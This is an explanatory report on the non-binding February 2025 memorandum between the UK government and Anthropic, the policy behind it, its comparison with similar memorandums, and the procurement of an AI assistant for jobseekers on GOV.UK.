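# The February 2025 memorandum between the UK government and Anthropic, and the GOV.UK jobseeker assistant

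## Who signed, and the government policy behind the agreement

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is a short, non-binding agreement between its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Anthropic, an American AI company. The two sides signed it on 13 February 2025 and said they would explore how AI could help people find government information and use public services online. In August 2025 DSIT invited bids to develop an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website and app for guidance and services. On 27 January 2026 DSIT announced that Anthropic would help build and pilot an assistant, starting with people looking for work. Anthropic described that project as building on the memorandum. Some press reports, including The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs*, call the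 memorandum a declaration of intent.

### The parties

Peter Kyle signed for the government as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. His department, DSIT, was also the "digital centre of government", a role Kyle had created to modernise public services across Whitehall. DSIT included the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and already had a research partnership with Anthropic. The department was therefore a possible customer of Anthropic, a tester of its models, and the ministry responsible for growing the British AI industry.

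That arrangement ended in July 2026, when the government broke up DSIT, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). GDS went to the culture and media department and AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, signed for the company. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chat window and that other organisations build into their own software. Some public bodies already used Claude, though the examples Anthropic gave when announcing the memorandum were smaller in scale than a national service like GOV.UK. Swindon Borough Council's free tool Simply Readable uses Claude to turn complex documents into versions that people with learning disabilities can follow more easily, and the European Parliament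 uses it to search its archives.

### What a memorandum of understanding is

Crown Commercial Service, a central purchasing body of the UK government, defines a memorandum of understanding as "a non-legally binding agreement between two parties, which shows intended common actions". The definition appears in its cloud services guidance, *Cross-departmental Memorandums of Understanding*.

The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, a guide for its staff, warns that the term "memorandum of understanding" has no specific meaning in English law. A document that has the basic elements of a contract, including offer, acceptance and an intention to create legal relations, is a contract whatever its heading. Drafters who want to avoid this include an express disclaimer. Kyle and Amodei's memorandum has one, and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and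 OpenAI on AI opportunities* repeats it word for word. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) between the Information Commissioner's Office and HM Government* (2026), an agreement with the data protection regulator, likewise creates no legal obligations. The disclaimer is therefore standard wording and does not indicate any special caution about Anthropic.

Officials also use memorandums where a contract is unavailable. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Memorandum of Understanding on Project Funding* (2016), a template for paying other departments or foreign governments to run projects, tells staff to use it only if a more formal contract is not possible, and to prefer a grant or commercial contract where one fits better. Anthropic is a company and can sign contracts, so the choice of a memorandum suggests the two sides had nothing definite to buy or sell yet. Crown Commercial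 Service does negotiate memorandums with cloud providers to set special terms and prices for the whole public sector, but the one with Anthropic contains no price.

A contract gives each side duties that a court can enforce. Procurement is the process by which a public body decides whom to contract with, and in the UK the Procurement Act 2023 governs it. For the GOV.UK assistant, this process included a public notice, a deadline for bids and an evaluation of them, all half a year after the memorandum. A minister can sign a memorandum with any company without a competition, because the government is not buying anything by signing. It cannot award contracts so freely, which is why the memorandum Kyle and Amodei signed also leaves future procurement decisions open.

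### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The policy behind the memorandum was a month old when Kyle signed. Soon after taking office, he had commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI, which the UK government published on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Clifford made 50 recommendations in three parts: build the computing power, data and skills that AI needs; get the public and private sectors to use it; and make sure that some of the leading AI companies are British.

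Clifford complained that good uses of AI in public services stayed small and isolated. His remedy was a method called Scan, Pilot, Scale.

In the Scan stage, officials find out what AI can currently do, match it to the problems where it would help most, and then choose which problem to try it on. Clifford wanted an AI lead for each of the government's five main policy goals and a team to follow the technology across departments. In Recommendation 33, he asked for two-way partnerships with AI companies, in which officials would learn what products were coming and the companies would learn what the government needed, early enough to shape what they built.

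In the Pilot stage, officials build a prototype or buy one quickly, evaluate whether the idea works and publish the results. They also decide whether to obtain the technology by building it in-house, buying it or running an innovation challenge. Clifford proposed procurement in steps, with small sums easy to get at the start and heavier controls added only as spending grows.

Scale means choosing which pilots to expand nationally. The successful ones get central money and senior support, and spread beyond the organisation that tried them. Clifford's model for this stage was a health service fund that had allocated £21 million to twelve imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to speed up the use of AI in diagnosis. Clifford also included "national AI tenders" in this stage, which are large procurements meant for services that many separate bodies run.

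The government replied the same day, in a document also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), that it intended to accept the recommendations on adoption in full. It agreed to explore partnerships with AI companies. As one of its "quick wins" for summer 2025, it promised to scale up an AI tool that would let citizens deal with government in a more personalised way. By January 2026, ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions as met, according to the government's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

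DSIT applied the method to GOV.UK almost at once. In a notice to the market of 25 March 2025, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), it described the Scan stage as already under way or done. This stage comprised partnerships with AI vendors to understand their technology and user research by the GOV.UK app team. The Pilot, in 2025/26, would test whether an assistant was valuable, technically feasible and deliverable, at first for people aged 16 to 34 making choices about education, apprenticeships and careers. DSIT would roll it out to all users in 2026/27 only if the pilot met all three tests, and it promised "clear go/no-go gates" within and between the stages. DSIT departed slightly from Clifford's plan by using the name "National AI Tender" for a process that began with choosing a partner for the pilot. In the plan, such tenders belong to the Scale stage, after a pilot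 has succeeded.

The memorandum looks like one of the vendor partnerships that recommendation 33 called for, and the dates fit, since DSIT published its notice less than six weeks after the signing. But DSIT named no company in the notice, and in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government instead credited the agreement to the new Sovereign AI unit. That unit comes from the third part of the plan, on British champions, and ministers had set it up to strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities. An agreement with an American company about online public services is an odd fit for that purpose. The government's list of what the unit did in its first year includes computing time for British researchers and start-ups, a dataset for drug discovery and a fellowship scheme, but not the memorandum.

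### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

The headline of the same press release was about the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025, the day after the signing, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

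Journalists covered the two announcements together, as in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a report for the business magazine Fortune, interpreted them as a turn away from safety. Meyer wrote that the institute had stopped watching for harms to society, such as bias and misinformation, and no longer seemed concerned with AI escaping human control. Meyer connected this to a wish to keep in step with the Trump administration. In the same week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling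 that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority.

Ministers and officials denied that anything of substance had changed. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said that its staff were scientists and should not be the ones deciding what counts as bias. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) added that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checks that AI systems do what their makers claim).

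Meyer's reading is wrong on loss of control. In the speech, Kyle listed AI that could "undermine human control" among the things the institute was studying, and called the loss of control over advanced AI potentially catastrophic. The letter to Onwurah repeats the warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Meyer's suspicion was reasonable at the time, because the press release does not mention the subject and the story went online before Kyle had spoken, at one minute past midnight in London. (It was still Thursday evening in New York, which is probably why Meyer dates the renaming to Thursday.)

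Meyer was right about bias, and the government had said the same. "Won't change" is hard to reconcile with an explicit list of things the institute will not focus on, especially since Meyer reported that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on some of these societal questions. But the institute's focus narrowed less than Meyer feared. In its January 2026 progress report, the government described £240 million for AISI to expand work that included "societal resilience", and cited an AISI study, published in Science, of how AI persuades people. Meyer had thought manipulation of public opinion was one of the topics the institute would drop.

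None of this shows that Anthropic got easier treatment in return for signing. The memorandum provides for AISI and Anthropic to continue their joint research on the risks of AI systems, and Amodei repeated that commitment in the release. In the joint announcement, Kyle presented security testing as a way to give the public confidence in AI, so that the public sector could then adopt it faster.

### Chatbots and agentic assistants

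The assistant that DSIT went on to commission is "agentic". Clifford defined agentic systems in the Action Plan as ones that "can be given an objective, then reason, plan and act to achieve it". GOV.UK Chat, a tool that GDS built, is instead a question-answering chatbot that draws its answers from published government guidance. It first ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had moved to Claude by January 2026, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026).

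Suppose a woman has lost a warehouse job after ten years and wants to move into care work. She asks a chatbot what help she can get with training, and it summarises the rules and links to the relevant pages. She has to think of the next question herself, and if she comes back a week later she may have to explain everything again. With an agentic assistant, she would state her aim. It would ask about her qualifications and how far she can travel, set out the steps in order (a course, then a check on whether it affects her benefits, then applications) and direct her to the right service for each. A week later it would pick up where she had stopped. A more ambitious version would book the course or send the application for her.

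Only that last version acts in the full sense of Clifford's definition. It is also the riskiest, because a wrong application may go in before she notices the mistake, while she can check an answer against the guidance before relying on it. In March 2025, DSIT listed "action taking" among the abilities it wanted. When Anthropic described the jobseeker assistant in January 2026, it listed career advice, access to training, explanations of support, routing to services and memory between visits, but did not mention completing forms for users.

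### Timeline

- 13 January 2025: The government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan and its response.
- 13 February 2025: Kyle and Amodei sign the memorandum.
- 14 February 2025: The government publishes the memorandum, and Kyle renames the AI Safety Institute.
- 25 March 2025: DSIT invites AI companies to early talks about an agentic assistant for GOV.UK.
- 18 August 2025: DSIT opens the tender for the assistant, under the name GOV.UK Companion.
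- 27 January 2026: DSIT and Anthropic announce that Anthropic will help build and pilot the jobseeker assistant.
- 21 July 2026: News breaks that the government is splitting up DSIT.

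## What the memorandum says and what it binds anyone to do

The memorandum has three sections and fewer than 500 words, and no court could enforce it. Its verbs still range in strength from "explore" to "will continue", and an outsider could check a few of the clauses against what happened afterwards.

### The text, clause by clause

In Section I, the preamble, the UK government and Anthropic agree that AI could transform government, the economy and most of society. They state a "shared intention" to work together on the biggest opportunities, guided by values such as shared prosperity and better public services. The section gives neither party a task.

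Section II opens with public services. The two sides "are collaborating to explore" how advanced AI tools could improve the way UK citizens get government information and services online. The present tense suggests that some work had begun before Kyle and Amodei signed. But a few meetings would be enough to count as exploring, as would a national service or a finding that the idea was unworkable. The stated aim is to advance best practices for the public sector's use of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and to encourage cooperation between government and "leading AI innovators". DSIT and Anthropic did not agree to write down and publish those best practices, so outsiders have no promised document to look for.

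The next clause applies only to the government, which "will prioritize" responsiveness to public needs, privacy and building trust when it develops AI services. (The memorandum uses the British spelling "recognise" elsewhere, so both sides probably helped draft it.) "Will" is firmer than "explore", but the clause doesn't specify whether privacy, for example, should come ahead of speed, cost or the usefulness of an assistant that remembers its users. The memorandum also sets no tests for the three principles. It could have required DSIT to publish the user research behind a service, its assessment of the risks to personal data, or survey results on whether people trust the answers. Trust is hard to promise in any case, because it depends on the public as much as on the government. Since the clause does not cover Anthropic, the company could neglect all three principles without departing from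 anything Amodei signed. Its duties on personal data come from data protection law.

The clause on safety research has the strongest wording in the document. DSIT and Anthropic "will continue" their research collaboration, through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. Because the collaboration already existed, people would have noticed if it had stopped. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* pointed out that the institute had been testing Claude before its release a few months earlier. But the clause sets no amount of work, so one joint paper a year would count as continuing. It also does not require Anthropic to hand over models before release. When Anthropic announced a similar agreement with Australia in 2026, it said that early access and the sharing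 of technical information had helped governments under its arrangements with the British, American and Japanese institutes. AISI's early access therefore presumably rests on its own partnership with the company, which the memorandum mentions but does not set out.

Section III is weaker because the two sides only "intend to deepen our partnership by exploring additional opportunities". It then lists four areas, introduced by "including", so the list is not exhaustive.

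- **Science.** The parties would look at how AI could speed up research, building on Anthropic's capabilities and on British strengths in research and "data assets". That phrase could cover anything from weather records to hospital records, but the clause names no dataset and gives Anthropic no access to one. When an MP asked about public data under the later OpenAI memorandum, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that it gave no access to such data and committed the government to no spending (Narayan (2025), in *OpenAI*). Anthropic's memorandum has no clause on either subject.
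- **Supply chain and infrastructure.** The entry is a single phrase about securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure. It could refer to chips, data centres or electricity. Neither side has a role in it, so there is nothing to check.
- **The innovation economy.** Anthropic's "systems and tools" would support start-ups, universities and other organisations. The parties did not settle whether this meant free access, a discount or ordinary sales. A university that bought Claude subscriptions at the list price would arguably fit the description.
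- **The Economic Index.** Under the heading "situational awareness", the government would draw on Anthropic's Economic Index to understand how AI is entering the economy. Anthropic had launched the index that same week, as Meyer noted, and it uses anonymised conversations with Claude to infer what kinds of work people do with AI. Of the four areas, this is the easiest to check, because a government report either cites the index or does not. It is also cheap for both sides, since Anthropic was producing the index anyway. As evidence about the British economy it has an obvious limit, because it covers the users of one company's product.

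In all three sections, every clause that involves Anthropic is joint. The only promise that one party makes alone is the government's promise about its three principles.

### The closing clause

The memorandum ends with two sentences on its legal effect. The first describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Either side can therefore stop at any time without giving a reason, and neither can sue the other for failing to explore something. The words about binding agreements mean that neither side can use the memorandum to change a contract between them, whether they made that contract before or after it. If DSIT later hired Anthropic to build an assistant, the contract for that work would set the privacy terms.

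The other sentence reads "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions." This is best read as meaning that signing does not determine what the government buys later, or from whom. The word "against" is a grammatical mistake. Officials dropped it from the memorandum with the Canadian company Cohere in June 2025 but restored it in the one with OpenAI in July.

That protects the government from a claim by Anthropic that Kyle had promised it work, and gives Anthropic some assurance that signing would not keep it out of a later competition. It also gives rival companies a public statement to quote if they think DSIT has already decided.

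The memorandum's sentence on procurement does not protect rival bidders against a head start. A company that spends months talking to a department learns what officials want and which problems they have noticed, and the officials get used to that company's product. Nothing in the memorandum requires DSIT to keep a record of its exchanges with Anthropic, publish it, or share it with other bidders. The memorandum is also not binding, so the sentence on procurement records the government's position and does not create a duty.

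Procurement law provides the enforceable protection. The Procurement Act 2023 was due to come into force on 24 February 2025, eleven days after the signing, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI Opportunities Action Plan impacts on public procurement*. The firm noted that the Act puts new emphasis on talking to suppliers before a competition, so that public bodies understand the technology they might buy. Early conversations with Anthropic were therefore consistent with the Act. Whether they gave the company an unfair advantage depends on how DSIT ran the later competition, and can't be determined from the memorandum.

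### What is missing from the text

The memorandum includes no price, grant or discount, and no statement that the parties expect none. Its only date is the date of signature, so the collaboration has no set start, end or review date. It requires no deliverables from either side, such as a report, prototype or trial. It also has no terms on data sharing, intellectual property or conflicts of interest.

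The memorandum does not mention GOV.UK, GDS or jobseekers, although its clause on online information and services plainly covers the kind of work GDS does. Its closest reference to jobseekers is a hope, in the passage on the Economic Index, that UK citizens will thrive in an economy that uses AI. It also does not mention Anthropic lending engineers to the government, which became a central part of the project Anthropic announced in January 2026.

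The memorandum also does not mention Claude. Its clause on public services refers to "advanced AI tools" and does not specify that they would be Anthropic's. The memorandum mentions the company's own "systems and tools" only later, in connection with start-ups and universities. The only Anthropic product it names is the Economic Index, which is a piece of research.

An assistant for jobseekers fits within the memorandum, but nobody could have predicted it from the text. A better search box for GOV.UK or a tool that translated official letters into plain English would have fitted equally well, even if another company had built it.

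### How Anthropic, DSIT and the press described it

Anthropic's announcement of 14 February 2025 was firmer than the document it described. Anthropic wrote that the collaboration would focus on the potential for Claude to improve how people in the UK use government information and services online, and that it would "establish" best practices, where the memorandum aims only to "advance" them. The announcement left out the government's three principles and the closing clause. It ended with a list of public bodies and partners already using Claude. Besides Swindon and the European Parliament, the list included the health department in Washington, DC, which had used Claude to build a bilingual chatbot, and the data company Palantir, which was working with Amazon's cloud business to bring Claude into classified American government systems. A reader could easily take the page for news of another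 customer, though Anthropic did call the document a memorandum of understanding near the top and did use the word "explore".

DSIT's press release described a "new agreement" and a "partnership" that would include sharing insights on how AI could transform public services. It mentioned Claude only in a quotation from Amodei, and it did not tell readers that the agreement was voluntary and non-binding. By July, DSIT had changed its practice and repeated the closing clause in the notes to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The UK government (2025) added in its press notes on the December agreement with Google DeepMind that there were no financial commitments.

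Some journalists went further than either announcement. Hersey's *US AI developer partners with UK government on sovereign AI* (2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the government had "appointed" Anthropic to develop its plans for sovereign AI and that the company would supply its AI assistant to government agencies. The memorandum provides for neither. The first claim probably came from DSIT's line crediting the Sovereign AI unit, and the second from Amodei's remark that the company looked forward to exploring how Claude could help agencies. Sifted's *UK drops safety in AI Security Institute rebrand* described research into using AI to cut costs, which the signed text does not mention. The Stack took the passage on start-ups and universities to mean that Anthropic's tools would be the default for them, though it then quoted the sentence on procurement. No clause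 makes Anthropic the default or excludes other companies.

Other reports were more accurate. Meyer called the agreement a "major deal" but noted that it was not exclusive and that nobody had mentioned financial terms. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* suggests a purchase in its headline, but the article's first sentence describes the two sides exploring how Claude could be used, and the article later reports the government's three principles. Even this article's mention of Claude comes from the publicity, since the signed text never names Claude.

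### Comparison with the other memorandums

Anthropic's memorandum was the first of a series. In March 2026, an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI memorandums were with British companies. In reply, the minister listed five memorandums in total, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic (Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*).

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) came next, on 9 June 2025. Unlike the others, it deals with telecoms research. NVIDIA, the chip company, intends to give British universities access to its computing, simulation tools and training so they can work on 6G and other networks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) followed a week later and also covers talent and defence. The UK government published its memorandum with OpenAI on 21 July. The UK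 government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published that December, is the longest of the five.

Amodei also agreed a comparable document between Anthropic and the Australian Government on 1 April 2026, more than thirteen months after the British one (Australian Government, 2026). It covers many of the same topics, including supply chains, start-ups and the Economic Index.

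| Parties and date | Binding force | Procurement | Public services | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government and Anthropic, February 2025 | Not legally binding | Does not prejudice later decisions | Explore better online access to information and services | "Will continue" joint research through AISI |
| UK government and NVIDIA, June 2025 | Not legally binding | Does not prejudice later decisions | None | None |
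| UK government and Cohere, June 2025 | Not legally binding | Does not prejudice later decisions | Explore tools for civil servants; possible pilots with GDS | Joint work on AI security; may explore research with AISI |
| UK government and OpenAI, July 2025 | Not legally binding | Does not prejudice later decisions | Identify uses across government, including help for citizens in finding their way around services | Joint work on risks; may expand its AISI partnership |
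| UK government and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Not legally binding; lasts 36 months | Neither advantage nor disadvantage in any competition | Explore uses across the public sector; may offer engineers | Priority technical access to frontier models for AISI |
| Australian Government and Anthropic, April 2026 | No legal effect intended | No preferential treatment | Explore support for the public service's AI plan | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |

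On binding force there is nothing to choose between them. None of the six creates a legal duty.

The procurement wording became stricter over time. The memoranda with Anthropic, NVIDIA, Cohere and OpenAI all express the same basic idea in slightly different words. By December 2025 DSIT had agreed with Google DeepMind that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any current or future competition. The two sides also said that they did not intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later procurement, and that they would process no personal data between them without a separate agreement. The Australian text is similarly direct and rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. Both address the concern that a partner might get a head start, which the clause in Anthropic's British memorandum does not. Like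 that memorandum, they are non-binding, but an official who favoured a partner would at least be contradicting a clear published statement.

On public services, Anthropic's memorandum most closely matches what became the GOV.UK assistant, since its first practical aim is to help citizens get information and services online. The difference is one of emphasis, because DSIT and OpenAI also agreed to look for ways to help citizens "navigate public services more effectively", which would cover the same assistant. The Cohere text goes further in one respect, by naming GDS as a possible partner in developing and piloting tools. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), an agreement with a company that makes synthetic voices, repeats the aim in Anthropic's memorandum almost word for word, adding an emphasis on accessibility and on languages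 such as Welsh.

On safety research, Anthropic's "will continue" is firmer than Cohere's "may include exploring", but Google DeepMind committed to more. It promised AISI priority technical access to its most advanced models and fuller exchange of information on what they can do. It also signed a separate research memorandum with the institute. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the research memorandum provides for shared data and joint publications and names initial topics, such as monitoring the written reasoning of AI models for signs of misalignment. Anthropic may well give AISI as much in practice, but the memorandum Amodei signed does not require it.

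Anthropic also made firmer promises to Australia than to the UK. In the Australian memorandum, Anthropic alone undertakes to bring its Australian operations into line with the government's expectations for data centres. The entry on supply chains is vague in the British memorandum and slightly more specific in the Australian one, which mentions forecasting the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in the region. The Australian text also names four sectors for the use of the Economic Index: natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Anthropic's publicity again went beyond the signed text. The company announced AUD$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions and said it would take part in joint safety evaluations, but neither is in the memorandum.

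So the British government promised Anthropic nothing of commercial value that it did not also offer to others. The February 2025 memorandum differs from the other four British ones in the table in two ways. It includes the government's undertaking on responsiveness, privacy and trust, which benefits the public, and it covers the use of the Economic Index, which Anthropic provides and later offered to Australia as well. If any company got special terms, it was Google DeepMind, whose memorandum allows for its engineers to help government departments and for a "Gemini for Government" offer built on its own model. Anthropic did have a head start that no wording about procurement could remove, since it signed about four months before NVIDIA and Cohere and about five before OpenAI.

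### The dispute over vagueness

Critics made most of their complaints about the OpenAI memorandum, but they also apply to Anthropic's, which has an identical closing clause and verbs that are no firmer. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported that the agreement had no performance indicators or other way to judge success. Onwurah called it "very thin on detail" and wanted assurances about public data. The Stack's *Much "may" and London summer hiring in OpenAI's deal with the UK* counted no firm commitments from OpenAI.

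Later events give the critics some support. In March 2026, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT, in answer to a freedom of information request, said it had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum. This did not break the agreement, which did not call for any trials. In Anthropic's case, the government commissioned a national assistant. Two texts with nearly the same force were followed by opposite results, which is good evidence that the wording did not decide either outcome.

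The memorandum's lack of specifics also makes it hard for Parliament to ask useful questions. When an MP asked in July 2025 what progress the department had made with Anthropic since February, the minister Feryal Clark answered that it had "continued to deepen its collaboration" and named no product, trial or date (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The answer was hard to fault because the memorandum does not set any either. The following March, the department was asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and again it named none (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

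A further objection is that a vague agreement can still be worth money to the company. In July 2025 the government announced a similarly vague partnership with Google Cloud. A government spokesperson told The Stack that it involved no specific commercial agreement and "sits outside of the Procurement Act", but added that being a strategic partner gave Google a visible position in the public sector market. The government has therefore acknowledged that such a partnership helps a supplier even when it buys nothing. The Guardian had compared the arrangement with Palantir, which began working for the government in 2020 for £1 and in 2023 won a £330 million contract for an NHS data platform. Palantir won that contract in a competition, so the case does not prove that the £1 deal secured it, but it does show why rivals care which companies start working with the government early.

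Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested the same commercial motive, that an early show of collaboration might win OpenAI a better deal later. It also pointed out that OpenAI's memorandum left the government free to accept a deal on Claude if Anthropic offered one. The memorandum evidently did not prevent DSIT from choosing Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant six months later.

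The argument for loose wording starts from that freedom. In February 2025 DSIT had not invited bids for an assistant or decided whom it should serve first. If Kyle had signed a text committing Anthropic to build a Claude-based assistant for jobseekers by a certain date, critics would have had much stronger grounds to complain that a minister had picked the supplier before the competition opened. Other companies might have decided not to bid. On this view, an agreement made before a competition should not specify products or prices, and it counts in the memorandum's favour that it does not name Claude.

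Ministers argued along these lines in a written answer on competition in the AI market, describing the 2025 memorandums as "a framework for voluntary collaboration" and adding that the ordinary competition and procurement rules still applied (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Supporters quoted in City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* called the OpenAI agreement a prudent early step.

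There is also an academic argument for flexibility. *Government AI adoption*, from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, warns that very detailed contracts for AI create "an illusion of accountability", because they try to fix in advance things that nobody can yet know. A department that specified an assistant in early 2025 might have found the specification out of date by the time anyone built it. But the argument only partly supports the memorandum, which is a page of intentions with no governance. The paper still recommends a formal contract, built around the relationship between the parties.

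Vagueness is defensible about what to buy and from whom, but not about how the two sides would conduct themselves in the meantime. DSIT has since shown that a non-binding memorandum can cover conduct. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026) is also voluntary, and states that neither side can claim damages if the other withdraws, yet it runs for a fixed 48 months. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, plans at least 60 student work placements and up to 8,000 hours of staff volunteering, so an MP could ask how many of the placements had happened and expect a number. Each side appoints a liaison officer, and a joint committee with Barnsley Council reviews the local part of the work every quarter.

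The comparison somewhat favours Cisco, because training places are easier to count than the results of "exploring" a technology. DSIT could not sensibly have set Anthropic a target for insights, but it could have given the collaboration an end date, named an official responsible for it, and promised to publish a list of meetings and a note of what each side had learned. None of this would have committed the government to buying anything, and the list of meetings would have been more useful to a company preparing a rival bid than the sentence on procurement.

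## How the procurement records connect the memorandum to the choice of Anthropic

DSIT published two notices about the GOV.UK assistant, one 40 days after Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum and the other in August 2025. Neither mentions the memorandum or Anthropic. Any link between the memorandum and the choice of supplier has to be inferred from the terms DSIT set, the order of events, and what ministers and Anthropic said afterwards.

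### The market engagement notice of March 2025

A public body publishes a market engagement notice when it wants to talk to suppliers before deciding what to buy. DSIT published its notice on 25 March 2025 and reserved the right to buy nothing. The vendor partnerships of the Scan phase came before the notice, so officials had been discussing agentic AI with unnamed companies before other suppliers heard about the project.

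DSIT next wanted to hear from companies that were developing agentic AI with "their own bespoke Large Language Models". A large language model is the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, and few companies build advanced ones. DSIT told consultancies, and firms that integrate, deploy or license other companies' AI, that the first tenders would not be relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. It also marked the opportunity as particularly suitable for small firms and charities, and did so again in August, though few of them seem likely to have qualified.

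Newcomers had six days to respond. DSIT held a 30-minute webinar on 31 March, allowed two people from each organisation to attend, and promised to make the recording available. It expected a one-year contract to begin on 16 May, with an estimated value of £0.

The pilot was for 16 to 34-year-olds choosing courses and careers. It had to pass DSIT's go/no-go gates before any national rollout, and DSIT left the rollout's terms open so that it could use what it learned. Winning the pilot would therefore not guarantee a company the national contract.

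### The August tender and the unpaid pilot

DSIT invited bids on 18 August in a second notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025). The product was now called GOV.UK Companion and would sit inside the GOV.UK app. DSIT also defined the product's first users by a "life event", entering or re-entering the workforce, instead of an age range. The pilot now covered a 50-year-old who had lost a job, but probably not a school-leaver choosing a degree.

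Bids were due at noon on 12 September. The work would run from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027, and the estimated value was again £0. DSIT would choose a supplier on technical merit alone, using criteria set out in a tender pack. The timetable left DSIT less than three weeks to score the bids and sign an agreement. DSIT did not announce Anthropic's selection until 27 January 2026, almost four months after the planned start.

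The notice gives no reason for the £0. techUK, the trade association for the British technology industry, explained it when describing the tender to its members on 1 September. Its *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) describes the main contract as a 12-month pro bono (unpaid) pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment". The winner would take on the parts with the highest technical risk. Other companies could expect paid contracts as the pilot developed, for work such as security, integration, accessibility, data engineering and testing. techUK cautioned that DSIT had not confirmed these contracts and that they still needed approval.

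At least one paid contract for related work followed. DSIT hired Mthree Corporate Consulting for £99,000 to provide cloud engineering for the "GOV.UK Agents initiative", according to an award notice published on 28 January (DSIT, 2026). The contract began on 27 January, the day DSIT announced Anthropic's selection, and ended on 31 March. DSIT bought the work through a framework, an arrangement that lets public bodies order from approved suppliers without a full new competition. The notice does not mention Anthropic or GOV.UK Companion, so the link is inferred from the initiative's name and the dates. If the link is right, taxpayers paid for some of the engineering around the assistant even if Anthropic charged nothing.

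### What "below threshold" means

DSIT marked both notices "below the relevant threshold". The full rules of the Procurement Act 2023 apply only to contracts whose estimated value reaches a threshold, which at the time was £139,688 for services bought by central government. A DSIT approval form gives the same figure. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Below-Threshold Contracts* (2026) explains that a department may award a contract below the threshold without any competition or ask a few companies it already knows for quotes.

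Above the threshold, a department normally has to hold a competition, and *Guidance: Competitive Tendering Procedures* (2026) describes two kinds. In an open procedure, any company can bid and the department chooses in a single stage. In a competitive flexible procedure, the department designs the stages itself. It can shortlist companies, negotiate with them, watch demonstrations or ask them to deliver a pilot, provided it explains in the tender notice how the process will work.

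In October 2025, DSIT's Commercial Innovation Hub opened a tender under the competitive flexible procedure, on behalf of the housing ministry, for an AI tool to help councils decide planning applications. The tender was valued at £10 million including VAT (Cabinet Office, 2026). DSIT would shortlist up to five bidders and have each spend two unpaid weeks building a prototype. The prototype presentation and written answers each counted for 40% of the final score, and price counted for 20%.

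In the March notice for the GOV.UK assistant, DSIT said the procurement would be one of the first to use the competitive flexible procedure. But DSIT valued the contract at £0 in the same notice, and departments don't need to use that procedure below the threshold. In August it listed the procedure as "Below threshold - open competition". DSIT may have always intended the flexible procedure for the paid national stage, or it may have simplified its plan over the summer.

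The value of a contract also determines what the public gets to see:

| Estimated value of a central government service contract | Competition | Before bids | After the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £12,000 | Optional | No notice required | No notice required |
| £12,000 up to the threshold | Optional | Tender notice, if the department advertises | Contract details notice, usually within 30 days |
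| At or above the threshold | Required, with limited exceptions | Tender notice | Explanation of scores to each bidder, award notice, then a contract details notice |

Above the threshold, the department normally also has to wait at least eight working days after the award notice before signing, which gives losing bidders time to object.

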